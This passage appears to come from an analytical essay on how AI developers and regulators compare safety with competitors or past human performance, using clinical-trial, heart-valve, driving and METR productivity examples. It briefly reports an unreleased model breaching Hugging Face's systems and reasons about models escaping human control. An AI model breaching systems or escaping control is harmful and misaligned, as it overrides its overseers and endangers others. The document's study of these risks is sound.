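Anthropic's first policy, published in 2023, allowed it to loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. Anthropic would have had to consult governments first. In October 2024 it adopted a broader rule and kept it in the May 2025 version of the policy. Williams and colleagues quote Anthropic's explanation that it might lower its safeguards under this rule because its own addition to the risk "would be small". Anthropic also promised to acknowledge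 the overall risk and urge the US government to act.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) added a clause about competitors that the original framework lacked. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

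Google DeepMind moved partly in the other direction. In February 2025, it said its adoption of certain protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. It removed that statement from its third framework, which Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. The new version still allowed the company to adjust security if other public models had similar capabilities and weaker protection.

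OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* has no clause about competitors, but it did not replace the *Preparedness Framework*. When OpenAI (2026) published the new document in May, it said the older one remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the *Preparedness Framework* would change too. An unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that another model, Astra, might reach the framework's critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

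OpenAI kept using its old framework while rewriting it. It applied its critical threshold to Astra in *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026). In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026), it said it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices for safe training.

OpenAI's response in August did not depend on what competitors did. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models were behaving as intended. This shows that a company can tighten its safeguards because of its own models' capabilities, even in a competitive market. But OpenAI acted after a serious incident, so its response is weak evidence of what a company would do if a competitor simply released a less protected model.

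### The case for comparing models with competitors' models

A safeguard may achieve little if criminals can easily get the same help elsewhere. Suppose a company spends heavily to prevent the theft of a model when anyone can already download an equally capable one. A thief would gain almost nothing by stealing the company's model. Google DeepMind similarly argues that some protections have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

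Strict safeguards can also be expensive. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitored. A company that bears such costs alone may lose customers to a competitor with weaker safeguards, which could raise total risk.

Williams and colleagues agree that measuring marginal risk is generally sensible, and that relaxing a safeguard can seem reasonable when similar models lack it. But they point out that strong safeguards can also bring commercial benefits. A good safety record can attract customers and staff, and a company that acts early may be better prepared for new laws.

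The argument for comparison is strongest for model theft when an equally capable model is freely available. Other developers can test such a model directly, and nobody can recall all the copies. The EU's code of practice appears to allow companies to consider freely available models when they choose their security measures. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether the code allows companies to do the same when they choose safeguards against other harms.

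### Can a company tell whether its competitor is less safe?

To rely on a clause about competitors, a company has to show that the competitor's model is dangerous enough and has weaker safeguards, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. Williams and colleagues argue that the company could easily get each of these judgments wrong.

Developers struggle to measure even their own models' abilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections before it had determined whether the model definitely needed them. A competitor would know less about the model and might have to rely on public test results that come from different methods or exaggerate its abilities.

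Safeguards are even harder to assess from outside. A company may keep some of them secret so that attackers cannot study them, and a few test conversations will not reveal them all. Two companies can also achieve similar protection by different methods. If a company overlooks some of its competitor's safeguards, it may wrongly conclude that the competitor has weaker protection and weaken its own in response.

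These mistakes are unlikely to cancel out, because a company under commercial pressure has an incentive to believe that its safeguards are stronger than necessary. OpenAI's requirement for rigorous confirmation addresses part of this problem, but its framework did not explain how the company would make the comparison.

### Why the number of users matters

Even an accurate comparison can fail to show an increase in harm if more people use the less safe systems. For example, two groups of clinics might each handle a million renewals a year, with Group A's agent making 13 serious errors per 10,000 renewals and Group B's making 7. If Group B weakens its checks until its agent also makes 13, it can truthfully claim to be no more dangerous than Group A, but its patients will suffer 600 more serious errors a year.

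Williams and colleagues make the same point about chatbots that give bad health advice or encourage suicide. These harms tend to increase with the number of people who use an unsafe model, and the users of one company's unsafe model are at risk whether or not other companies' models are also unsafe.

Deliberate misuse is different, because one dangerous model may be enough for a determined attacker. A new model could leave total risk unchanged if every attacker would otherwise use the competitor's model. But some attackers may not know about the competitor's model or may find it difficult to run. Others could combine two models with different strengths to do something neither could help with alone.

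The argument for matching a competitor is especially weak when the danger comes from the model's own actions. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2%. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might also make each other more dangerous, such as by exchanging code.

### How small increases accumulate

If companies may relax their safeguards whenever a competitor does, the least careful company can set the standard for the whole industry. Williams and colleagues distinguish a sudden race to the bottom, in which many companies respond at once to a single competitor, from a gradual decline that nobody notices. In the gradual decline, every company can correctly judge that its own contribution is small.

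OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would slow such a decline but might not stop it. Its safeguards could end up only slightly stronger than the weakest in the industry, and if the developer with the weakest safeguards relaxed them again, OpenAI could follow. A company that kept its safeguards fixed would avoid this problem but might lose business.

Other industries rarely accept this reasoning. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company weaken its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. Their closest parallel is virus research. One more laboratory working with a virus may add little risk if several already do, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

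Courts may also reject the argument that the harm would have happened anyway. In one of the brief's examples, a worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mine could argue that the worker would have become ill without its asbestos. Some courts would still hold every mine liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a harm the mines caused together. An AI company that adopted a safeguard and then removed it might be in a worse position, since it could not claim that the risk was unforeseeable.

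These objections show how competitor clauses could increase risk, but the brief does not document a case in which a company used one to lower its safeguards. The objections are still a good reason not to rely on marginal risk alone, because no single company's assessment would reveal the total risk.

### Limiting the total

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could promise to keep their safety standards at least as strict as prevailing industry standards, and share enough information for others to do the same. This would stop one company from falling behind the rest, but not stop the whole industry from becoming less safe.

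Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, publish more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. The last step requires someone to decide how much total risk is acceptable and to track the total. No single company can do either for the whole industry.

For the prescription agent, a regulator could fairly easily collect error reports from all clinics and set an absolute ceiling of 10 serious errors per 10,000 renewals. An agent that made 13 would then fail even if its predecessor made 10.

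Nobody can count attempts to make biological weapons in the same way. A fixed pre-AI baseline is a partial substitute, because each new model's allowance is measured from the same starting point. With a limit of 3 in the invented weapons example, no model by itself could raise successes above 4 per 10,000 attempts, however many models came before it. Attackers could still exceed that rate by using several permitted models together, so developers would also need to test combinations.

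## Can past human performance replace a live control group?

Suppose every clinician in the example now uses the AI tool. The clinics still have records of 100,000 renewals that clinicians handled without it. Those renewals included 100 serious errors, or 10 per 10,000. Comparing the agent with these records would cost almost nothing, and nobody would have to give up the tool. Statisticians call past data used this way a historical control, which replaces a concurrent control, a comparison group observed at the same time.

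The trouble is that a historical control also differs from the new group in everything else that has changed since.

### How old records mislead

Patients in old records may differ from current patients. The FDA's *Considerations for the Design and Conduct of Externally Controlled Trials* (2023) gives the example of genetic disorders that doctors once diagnosed from symptoms and can now detect earlier with a test. Patients diagnosed earlier live longer after their diagnosis even if no treatment helps them, so a useless drug would seem to extend their lives if they were compared with past patients. The clinics would have a similar problem if they had recently begun to take requests online, because people who renew online may be younger and take fewer medicines.

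The surrounding care may have improved since the old records were made. Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues (2020), in *Summarising salient information on historical controls*, call the resulting bias "drift". If laboratories now alert clinics when a patient's kidneys are failing, the clinicians in those records would make fewer errors today. Anyone comparing the agent with the old records would then mistake the effect of the alerts for an effect of the agent.

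Definitions and tests change over time, sometimes while the name of the outcome stays the same. Past reviewers may have called an error "serious" only if it put a patient in hospital, whereas reviewers today may also include errors that could have done so.

Changes in reporting can bias the comparison against the agent. Suppose clinicians used to report their own errors and disclosed only half of them, but auditors now check everything the agent does. The clinicians' recorded error rate of 10 would then reflect a true rate of 20.

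In medicine, the errors from using historical controls have tended to favor the new treatment. *A roadmap to using historical controls in clinical trials* cites evidence that untreated patients in historical groups do worse than current control groups in randomized trials, possibly because trials have stricter entry criteria. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences, such as age, but the FDA warns that changes over time are "difficult to address using statistical analyses alone".

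### Pocock's conditions

In 1976 the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed six conditions for an acceptable historical control group. The table applies them to the prescription example.

| Pocock's condition | What it would require of the old renewals |
|---|---|
| The group received the same, precisely defined standard treatment as the current controls | Clinicians used the same tools and instructions as today |
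| It came from a recent study with the same entry requirements | The records cover the same kinds of request |
| Researchers evaluated the treatment in the same way | Reviewers used the same definition of a serious error and searched as hard for it |
| Important patient characteristics were similar | Patients had similar ages, illnesses and medicines |
| The same organization ran the study, with largely the same investigators | The same clinics and reviewers took part |
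| Nothing else suggests that the results should differ | No new laboratory alerts or pharmacy checks |

Records from before clinicians had the AI tool fail the first condition if the comparator is AI-assisted clinicians. If the comparator is unaided clinicians, the records may meet the first condition and fail several others. *Combining Real-World and Randomized Control Trial Data Using Data-Adaptive Weighting* (2021) applies the conditions to ordinary health records and finds that they cannot meet the fifth because they don't come from a study.

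Pocock's conditions were also meant for a more modest purpose than the clinics have in mind. Hatswell and colleagues explain that Pocock wanted to add old controls to a randomized control group so that it could be smaller, not to do without one.

Pocock later examined 19 cases in which researchers had carried the same treatment over from one trial to the next. Even then, the change in the death rate ranged from a 46% fall to a 24% rise, and chance could not easily explain four of the changes. If consecutive trials by the same researchers can differ this much, finding that the agent made 40% fewer errors than people did in old records (6 against 10) is weak evidence that the agent is safer.

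### When do regulators accept them?

In the FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft from June, the agency warns that externally controlled trials often have a high potential for bias. These are trials whose comparison group comes from outside the trial, either from an earlier time or from another place. They can still support a drug's effectiveness when:

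- doctors know well how the disease progresses without the drug;
- the two groups of patients are very similar;
- their other treatments are very similar;
- the outcome is objective and meaningful, and researchers define and measure it in comparable ways;
- observation starts at a comparable point;
- the effect is so large that bias is unlikely to explain all of it.

The last condition matters most for AI agents. It goes back at least to Peto and Pike's *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*, which accepted that historical controls may be enough if a treatment cures almost everyone who would previously have died. Drugs for rare diseases sometimes have effects nearly that large. *The Use of External Controls in FDA Regulatory Decision Making* (Jahanshahi, Gregg and colleagues, 2021) found that the FDA had accepted external controls in 45 approvals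 between 2000 and 2019, mostly for rare diseases. One was for sebelipase alfa, which doctors gave to nine infants with a fatal enzyme deficiency. Six were alive at a year old, compared with none of 21 untreated infants in old records.

An agent that is about as safe as clinicians cannot produce an effect like that. The FDA's 2023 draft, still not final in June 2026, covers safety as well as effectiveness and advises against using external controls to show non-inferiority. A small bias can hide the small difference that a non-inferiority trial has to rule out. A rule that lets an agent be slightly worse than clinicians, and measures the clinicians' performance from old records, therefore does what the draft advises against.

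The FDA also wants researchers to choose the external group before the trial begins. Someone who already knows the results of several old studies can pick the one with the worst outcomes. A developer with ten years of clinic records could likewise choose the worst year.

Past data are used more often for medical devices. Mooghali, Dhruva and colleagues (2025), in *Nonconcurrent Control Use in FDA Approval of High-Risk Medical Devices*, studied 88 high-risk devices, such as implants, that the FDA approved from 2019 to 2023. For 52 of them, at least one main analysis of safety or effectiveness relied on past data or on a numerical target. There were 79 such analyses, and 78 met their goal. The study included only approved devices, which partly explains the high success rate. The FDA's public summaries explained the lack of an ordinary control group for only 3 of the 79 analyses, and compared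 the old patients with the new ones for only 10. In the analyses that used historical controls, the old data had typically been published about 11 years before the approval.

### Heart valves: a fixed number that had to change

Regulators can also use past results to set a numerical threshold that every new product must meet. Mooghali and colleagues define objective performance criteria as pass-or-fail targets for devices, taken from earlier trials or registries.

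Artificial heart valves are the classic case of using past results in place of a live control group. In the 1990s the FDA set criteria for complications such as blood clots, bleeding and infection, based on the rates seen with existing valves. For infection, the criterion was 1.2% per valve-year (one valve in one patient for one year). A manufacturer had to show that its new valve's rate was below 2.4%, twice the criterion. This typically required 800 valve-years of data. Over 800 valve-years, a valve model with the usual rate would have about 10 infections, and one at the limit would have about 19.

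This meant manufacturers didn't have to randomize patients between valves, and everyone knew the target in advance. It worked reasonably well because the complications were well defined and surgeons had been counting them for decades.

But a target based on old rates gets easier to meet as ordinary care improves. Suppose the usual infection rate falls from 1.2% to 0.6% while the criterion stays the same. A new valve with a rate of 1.2% would then have twice the usual rate, yet it would still have roughly a three-in-four chance of passing. In 2014, Wu and colleagues published updated criteria based on newer valve studies. They lowered most of the rates and gave separate figures for the aortic and mitral valves, which have different risks.

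A regulator could set a similar criterion for prescription renewals, but it could become outdated sooner because clinicians' AI tools change every few months, unlike the surgeons' tools. If AI-assisted clinicians' errors fall by 30% a year, as in the example, a criterion of 4 per 10,000 will be twice their error rate after about two years.

### PURPOSE 1: estimating a group that nobody could recruit

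HIV prevention trials stopped using placebo groups once researchers had shown that a daily pill prevents infection. But a trial that compares a new drug only with the pill is hard to interpret, because many people don't take the pill regularly and its benefit varies between trials.

PURPOSE 1 (Bekker et al., 2024) tested lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection to prevent HIV, in more than 5,000 young women and adolescent girls in South Africa and Uganda. Participants received either lenacapavir or one of two daily pills. To estimate how many would have become infected without any of these drugs, the researchers used a blood test that distinguishes recent infections from older ones. They applied it to the roughly 8,100 people who had come forward for the trial, including those they turned away because they already had HIV.

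In simplified form, the calculation is:

yearly infection rate ≈ recent infections ÷ (uninfected people × years for which an infection counts as recent)

For example, suppose screening finds 10,000 uninfected people and 120 whose infections the test classifies as less than half a year old. The rate is then 120 ÷ (10,000 × 0.5), or 2.4 infections per 100 people a year. The full method also corrects for older infections that the test wrongly classifies as recent.

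| | Infections | Rate per 100 people a year |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated background | — | 2.41 |
| Lenacapavir | 0 of 2,134 | 0 |
| Newer daily pill | 39 of 2,136 | 2.02 |
| Older daily pill | 16 of 1,068 | 1.69 |

At the background rate, about 47 of the women on lenacapavir would have become infected. None did, and no plausible error in the estimate could explain the difference. The trial also had a live control group, since it randomly assigned women to lenacapavir injections or the older pill, and the injections were clearly better.

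The method was much less informative for the newer pill, because the infection rate of 2.02 among women assigned to it was not clearly different from the background rate. The pill might have prevented a modest share of infections, or the women in the trial might have had a slightly lower risk anyway because they received regular testing and counseling.

The background estimate is better than an ordinary historical control because it came from the same places, shortly before treatment began, and from people who wanted to join the trial. The clinics could do something similar by auditing a large sample of clinicians' renewals from the last few months before the agent takes over. That would deal with most of the changes in patients and care, but the differences in errors, 6 versus 4 or 6 versus 10, would still be much smaller than the trial's difference of 0 versus 47 infections.

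### How much weight should old data get?

The clinics can use the old records without trusting them completely. Suppose they have also reviewed 20,000 recent renewals by clinicians and found 8 serious errors, or 4 per 10,000. A statistical method called the power prior combines the two sets of data but gives the old one less weight.

Let λ be the clinicians' current error rate. The likelihood, *L*, measures how well each possible value of λ explains a set of data. The power prior raises the likelihood of the old data to a power *a* between 0 and 1:

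updated belief about λ ∝ *L*(λ | current data) × *L*(λ | old data)<sup>*a*</sup> × initial belief about λ

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". An old renewal counts as much as a current one if *a* is 1, and not at all if *a* is 0.

When errors are independent, raising the likelihood to the power *a* has the same effect as shrinking the old dataset. The 100 errors in 100,000 renewals become 100*a* errors in 100,000*a* renewals. If the clinics start with no view about which rates are more likely, the best single estimate is:

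λ = (8 + 100*a*) ÷ (20,000 + 100,000*a*)

| Weight of old data (*a*) | Errors counted | Renewals counted | Estimated errors per 10,000 | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 120,000 | 9 | 7.4 to 10.9 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 30,000 | 6 | 3.6 to 9.5 |
| 0 | 8 | 20,000 | 4 | 1.7 to 7.9 |

With a margin of zero, an agent that makes 6 errors passes easily if the old data get full weight, just passes at a weight of 0.1, and fails at any lower weight. Full weight also gives the narrowest interval, but it makes the estimate so inaccurate that the interval excludes 4, the true rate of AI-assisted clinicians in the example.

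Even at a weight of 0.1, the old dataset is so large that it supplies a third of the renewals counted. A regulator should therefore check how many old cases that weight adds, as well as the weight itself.

Someone could fix the weight before seeing the results, although it is hard to justify choosing 0.1 over 0.05. Hatswell and colleagues describe several methods that instead use the data to set the weight, giving old data less the more they differ from the current data. The simplest, called test-then-pool, combines the two groups only if they don't differ significantly. It would work well here because if clinicians still made 10 errors per 10,000 renewals, the chance of finding 8 or fewer in 20,000 would be about 1 in 500, so the clinics would discard the old records.

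But if they had reviewed only 2,000 current renewals and found one error, the difference from the two errors expected at the old rate would not have been significant. Pooling would then have given an estimate of 9.9 per 10,000, and the agent would have passed. The test is least likely to detect a real difference when current data are scarce, which is when the clinics most want to borrow old data.

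Hatswell and colleagues warn that none of these methods is guaranteed to keep false positives at the intended 5%. They consider simple pooling acceptable only when the two groups come from essentially the same study, which is rare. The FDA has still become more open to methods of this kind. According to *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, the agency's January 2026 draft guidance lets drug companies use earlier data in their main analysis if they justify their method and show that it will not bias the results.

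### When people refuse to work without AI

All these methods work better with at least some current controls, but the clinics may struggle to find any if the comparator is unaided clinicians. Software development shows how quickly this can happen.

In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomized trial described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers listed real tasks from software projects they knew well, and 246 tasks were randomly assigned to either allow or forbid AI use. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterward still believed it had made them 20% faster.

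METR began a second study in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of them from the first study. They submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported these estimates:

| Developers | Change in completion time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025: 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Later study: 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Later study: 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

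The later figures suggest that AI had begun to save time, but both intervals include no effect. METR considers them only very weak evidence of the size of the change, because the control condition was becoming unreliable. Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Some were also less likely to finish tasks when they were not allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

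All of this probably made AI's benefit look smaller than it was, since the missing people and tasks were likely to be the ones AI helped most. METR had cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have contributed. But METR thinks the main cause was developers' higher expectations of AI, and it expects the problem to get worse as models improve.

Both studies measured speed, so they don't show whether developers who used AI introduced more or fewer dangerous bugs. But the same refusals would distort a comparison of error rates. Suppose again that all serious errors occur in the difficult tenth of renewals, and that clinicians keep half of those out of a trial because they want to use the tool for them. Out of every 10,000 renewals, 9,500 remain, and unaided clinicians make 5 errors in them, or 5.3 per 10,000. An agent that handled all 10,000 and made 6 errors would seem more dangerous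 than unaided clinicians, although they would have made 10 errors on the same renewals.

Asking people what would have happened without AI is a poor substitute for a live control group. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. When Epoch AI, a research group, studied how much time a coding agent saved, it had no comparison group of engineers working without AI, so it asked language models to estimate how long the work would have taken without the agent. It acknowledged that engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

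### How to keep a live comparison

The best remedy is still to assign requests at random to the agent or to clinicians during the same period, so that any change in patients, laboratory alerts or auditing affects both groups. If the comparator is AI-assisted clinicians, nobody has to give up a tool. This mostly avoids METR's problem and is a practical argument for the AI-assisted baseline. But a regulator who wants the agent to preserve half of the tool's benefit also needs to know how clinicians perform without the tool, and must get that figure some other way.

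Adding old data can reduce the number of people needed in the randomized control group. *Stratified Randomization Incorporating Historical Control Data* (2026) describes such hybrid designs, in which the comparison among current patients stays randomized even if the old data are misleading. Peto and Pike also suggested checking new results against old ones. For example, if the clinicians in a trial made far more errors than clinicians usually do, the agent's apparent advantage might be due to chance.

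To measure unaided performance, the clinics could pay clinicians to work without AI for a short time. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, because people are more likely to comply with them. This gets expensive when errors are rare. If each renewal takes two minutes, 20,000 take about 670 hours and cost about $100,000 at $150 an hour. Unaided clinicians would make about 20 serious errors across those renewals, so their estimated rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 15 per 10,000. They might also be more careful than usual for a few well-paid days, or less capable because they had got used to AI.

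Giving everyone the same tasks prevents people from holding back the ones they dislike. It also makes rare errors easier to study, because researchers can include many dangerous cases and reuse them in later years. But set tasks can be less realistic than ordinary work. Becker and colleagues point out that earlier experiments with artificial programming tasks had found large gains from AI, including one of 56% on a simple web server, a task that probably resembled much of the models' training data. Researchers also can't calculate an error rate for ordinary work from selected cases unless they know how often each kind of case occurs.

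Using a fixed task doesn't guarantee a group that works without AI either. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours speeding up a program that trains AI models. METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This is a good way to measure how fast the AI-assisted baseline is changing, but nobody in the study worked without AI.

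METR has also considered assigning each developer to use AI on all of their tasks or none of them. Developers could then no longer choose tasks based on whether they might have to do them without AI, but even more people might refuse to join. The results would also be less precise, because differences between developers would add to the uncertainty.

The remaining option is to keep a small group on the older way of working after most of the work has switched to the new one. Whether this is ethical depends on which way is safer. If the group of clinics that handles a million renewals a year kept 2% of them with unaided clinicians, those 20,000 renewals would lead to about 12 more serious errors a year than if the clinicians had the tool, which is hard to justify just to maintain a baseline. But if the agent has taken over and makes 6 errors, keeping 2% with AI-assisted clinicians would prevent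 about 4 errors a year and show how well people could still do the job.

The clinics would have to choose these requests at random and keep the clinicians' tools up to date, or the group would gradually become another historical control. They would also have to decide how many clinicians to keep in the group. Ten who handled 2,000 renewals each would stay in practice, whereas 200 who handled 100 each might not. But a group of ten could easily be unrepresentative. If one clinician in ten is careless, a random group of ten has about a 35% chance of including no careless clinicians.

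## How much evidence shows that a rare harm is rare enough?

A test that finds no serious errors is good evidence of safety only if a dangerous agent would probably have failed it. Suppose a clinic tries the prescription agent on 500 renewals and finds no serious errors. An agent that makes 6 serious errors per 10,000 renewals would have about a 74% chance of the same result.

### The rule of three

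Let *p* be the chance of a serious error in each renewal. If errors are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* renewals is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

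*p* ≈ 3/*n*

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a simple formula to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a procedure. After *n* operations without a disaster, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3/*n*. The formula works well when *n* is above 30.

After 500 renewals without an error, the agent's error rate could still be as high as 60 per 10,000. Showing that a harm happens less than once in 10,000 renewals takes 30,000 renewals without that harm, which a group of clinics that handles a million renewals a year would complete in 11 days. Showing that a harm happens less than once in 10 million renewals would take the same clinics 30 million renewals without it, or 30 years.

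If one error occurs, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the test needs 47,000 renewals instead of 30,000. After two errors, the limit is about 6.3/*n* and the test needs 63,000.

The rule gives an upper limit on the error rate rather than an estimate of it, so it is a poor way to compare agents. If one agent makes no errors in 1,000 renewals and another makes none in 10,000, their limits are 30 and 3 per 10,000, but this doesn't show that the first is more dangerous. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using the rule in comparisons can lead to incoherent decisions, and that the pessimism in these limits builds up when several are combined.

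The rule is also of little use for an agent that makes occasional errors. To show that the agent's error rate is below the limit of 7 per 10,000, the clinic would need about 4,300 renewals in a row without an error. The agent makes 6 errors per 10,000, which is within the limit, but it has only about an 8% chance of completing that many renewals without one. The rule is better suited to harms that an agent should almost never cause, such as sending the same wrong dose to thousands of patients.

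### How far would a car have to drive?

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) did the same calculation for self-driving cars. In 2013, US road traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without killing anyone to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

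The 275 million miles are a minimum because they are enough only if the cars kill no one. Cars that were 20% safer than human drivers would still kill someone about every 115 million miles, so they would have only about a 9% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death.

If self-driving cars sometimes kill people, researchers have to compare the cars' death rate with that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that cars 20% safer than human drivers would need about 5 billion miles of driving to have a 50% chance of showing that they were safer, and 11 billion to have an 80% chance. Cars that were 5% safer would need 215 billion.

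The numbers rise so fast because the required distance depends on the square of the gap between the two rates, so halving the gap quadruples the miles. A non-inferiority margin can therefore save a lot of driving. If the cars were 20% safer than people but the test only had to rule out their being 20% more dangerous, the gap would double and the 11 billion miles would fall to about 2.8 billion.

All these figures treat the human death rate as known and fixed. But the rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and Kalra and Paddock call it "a moving target". A fair comparison would also have to allow for uncertainty about the human rate, and that would require even more miles.

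### Testing the prescription agent

With a live control group, both rates are uncertain. The number of renewals that each group needs is approximately:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (agent's rate + clinicians' rate) ÷ (margin − agent's extra errors)²

The 1.96 means that an agent exactly at the margin has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. The 0.84 gives the agent being tested an 80% chance of passing, which statisticians call 80% power.

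The agent makes 6 errors per 10,000 renewals and AI-assisted clinicians make 4, so the agent is 2 worse. With a margin of 3, the gap is only 1 per 10,000, and each group needs 7.85 × 0.001 ÷ 0.0001², or about 785,000 renewals. A safer agent would need far fewer:

| Agent's true errors per 10,000 | Gap to the limit of 7 | Renewals in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 785,000 |
| 5 | 2 | 177,000 |
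| 4 | 3 | 70,000 |
| 2 | 5 | 19,000 |

If the clinic knew that clinicians' true rate was exactly 4, it could test the original agent alone, on about 471,000 renewals. The live comparison uses more than three times as many in total, but it avoids the problems with old records.

Even if each group got 50,000 renewals a month, which is more than the example's clinics could supply, the trial would take nearly 16 months. Over that time, the assisted clinicians' rate would fall from 4 to about 2.5 per 10,000 because their tool keeps improving. The agent's rate would then be 3.5 per 10,000 higher than theirs, which is outside the margin.

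The agent's chance of passing the trial would also drop from 80% to about 8%. The clinicians would average about 3.2 errors per 10,000 over the whole period, so the trial would measure a difference of about 2.8 instead of 2. The smaller trial, for an agent that makes 4 errors, would end within six weeks, before the clinicians had improved much.

Updating the agent during the trial leaves less data on each version. If its developer releases a new version every month, each version handles only 50,000 renewals. An agent that makes 6 errors would have only about a one-in-ten chance of passing on a month's data. The developer could pool the months, but the result would be an average across sixteen versions, of which only the latest was still in use.

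The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but a single cause could produce many errors. For example, if a laboratory changed the units in its reports, the agent could misread them until somebody noticed. If the agent's errors came in batches of ten, at the same average rate of 6 per 10,000, each group would need about 5 million renewals. Short tests would also become misleading. The agent would have a 5% chance of completing 5,000 renewals without an error if errors were independent, but about a 74% chance if they came in batches of ten.

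### Diabetes drugs: counting events instead of patients

Drug regulators have to do the same arithmetic. Type 2 diabetes drugs used to win approval mainly by lowering blood sugar, but a 2007 analysis of 42 trials linked one of them, rosiglitazone, to 43% more heart attacks. In response, the FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) set two limits on how much a new drug might raise the risk of events such as heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease.

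Before approving a drug, the FDA required the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its risk ratio to be below 1.8. If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company would generally have to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. The FDA also considered the estimate itself, so an estimated 50% increase in risk would not be reassuring even if the interval ended below 1.8.

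For trials with two groups of equal size, the number of events needed to rule out a risk ratio *R* is about:

4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ (ln *R*)²

For a harmless drug to have a 90% chance of passing, a trial needs about 122 events to rule out a ratio of 1.8 and about 611 to rule out 1.3. The formula does not include the number of patients, because patients who stay well add hardly any information about the ratio.

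Companies therefore had to find patients who were likely to have heart attacks. Earlier trials had mostly enrolled people at fairly low risk. In a background paper for its advisers, the FDA (2018) compared the evidence on three drugs from before and after the rule:

| Drug | Events when first reviewed | Events in the later trial |
|---|---|---|
| Saxagliptin | 40 | 1,222 |
| Liraglutide | 38 | 1,302 |
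| Alogliptin | 18 | 621 |

If 18 events were split evenly between two groups, they could rule out only a risk in one group more than about 2.5 times that in the other. An even split of 1,222 events could rule out a risk more than about 12% higher.

The trials also counted several kinds of event together, usually heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease or stroke. This gave them more events to analyze but could hide a harm that affected only one kind. Even the combined count was sometimes too small to detect modest effects. Birker, Meier and Nauck (2022) estimated that some smaller trials had only a 51% to 69% chance of detecting a 15% difference (*Statistical power for MACE and individual secondary endpoints in cardiovascular outcomes trials*).

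By October 2018, companies had completed trials of eight drugs under the rule. None raised the risk of the combined outcome, and some lowered it. But one trial found more hospital admissions for heart failure, and another research program found more amputations, neither of which the rule was written to detect.

The reassurance required large trials. *Evaluating the cardiovascular safety of new medications for type 2 diabetes* counted seventeen, completed or under way, with more than 140,000 participants in total, and called for a rethink when only five had finished. The FDA's 2020 draft, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus*, withdrew and replaced the 2008 rule. It asks for at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to a new drug in late-stage trials, including minimum numbers of older patients and patients with heart or kidney disease. By the rule of three, a harm that never appeared in 4,000 patient-years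 could still occur up to 7.5 times per 10,000 patient-years. The FDA's advisers wanted the need for later trials to depend on warning signs in a drug's own data.

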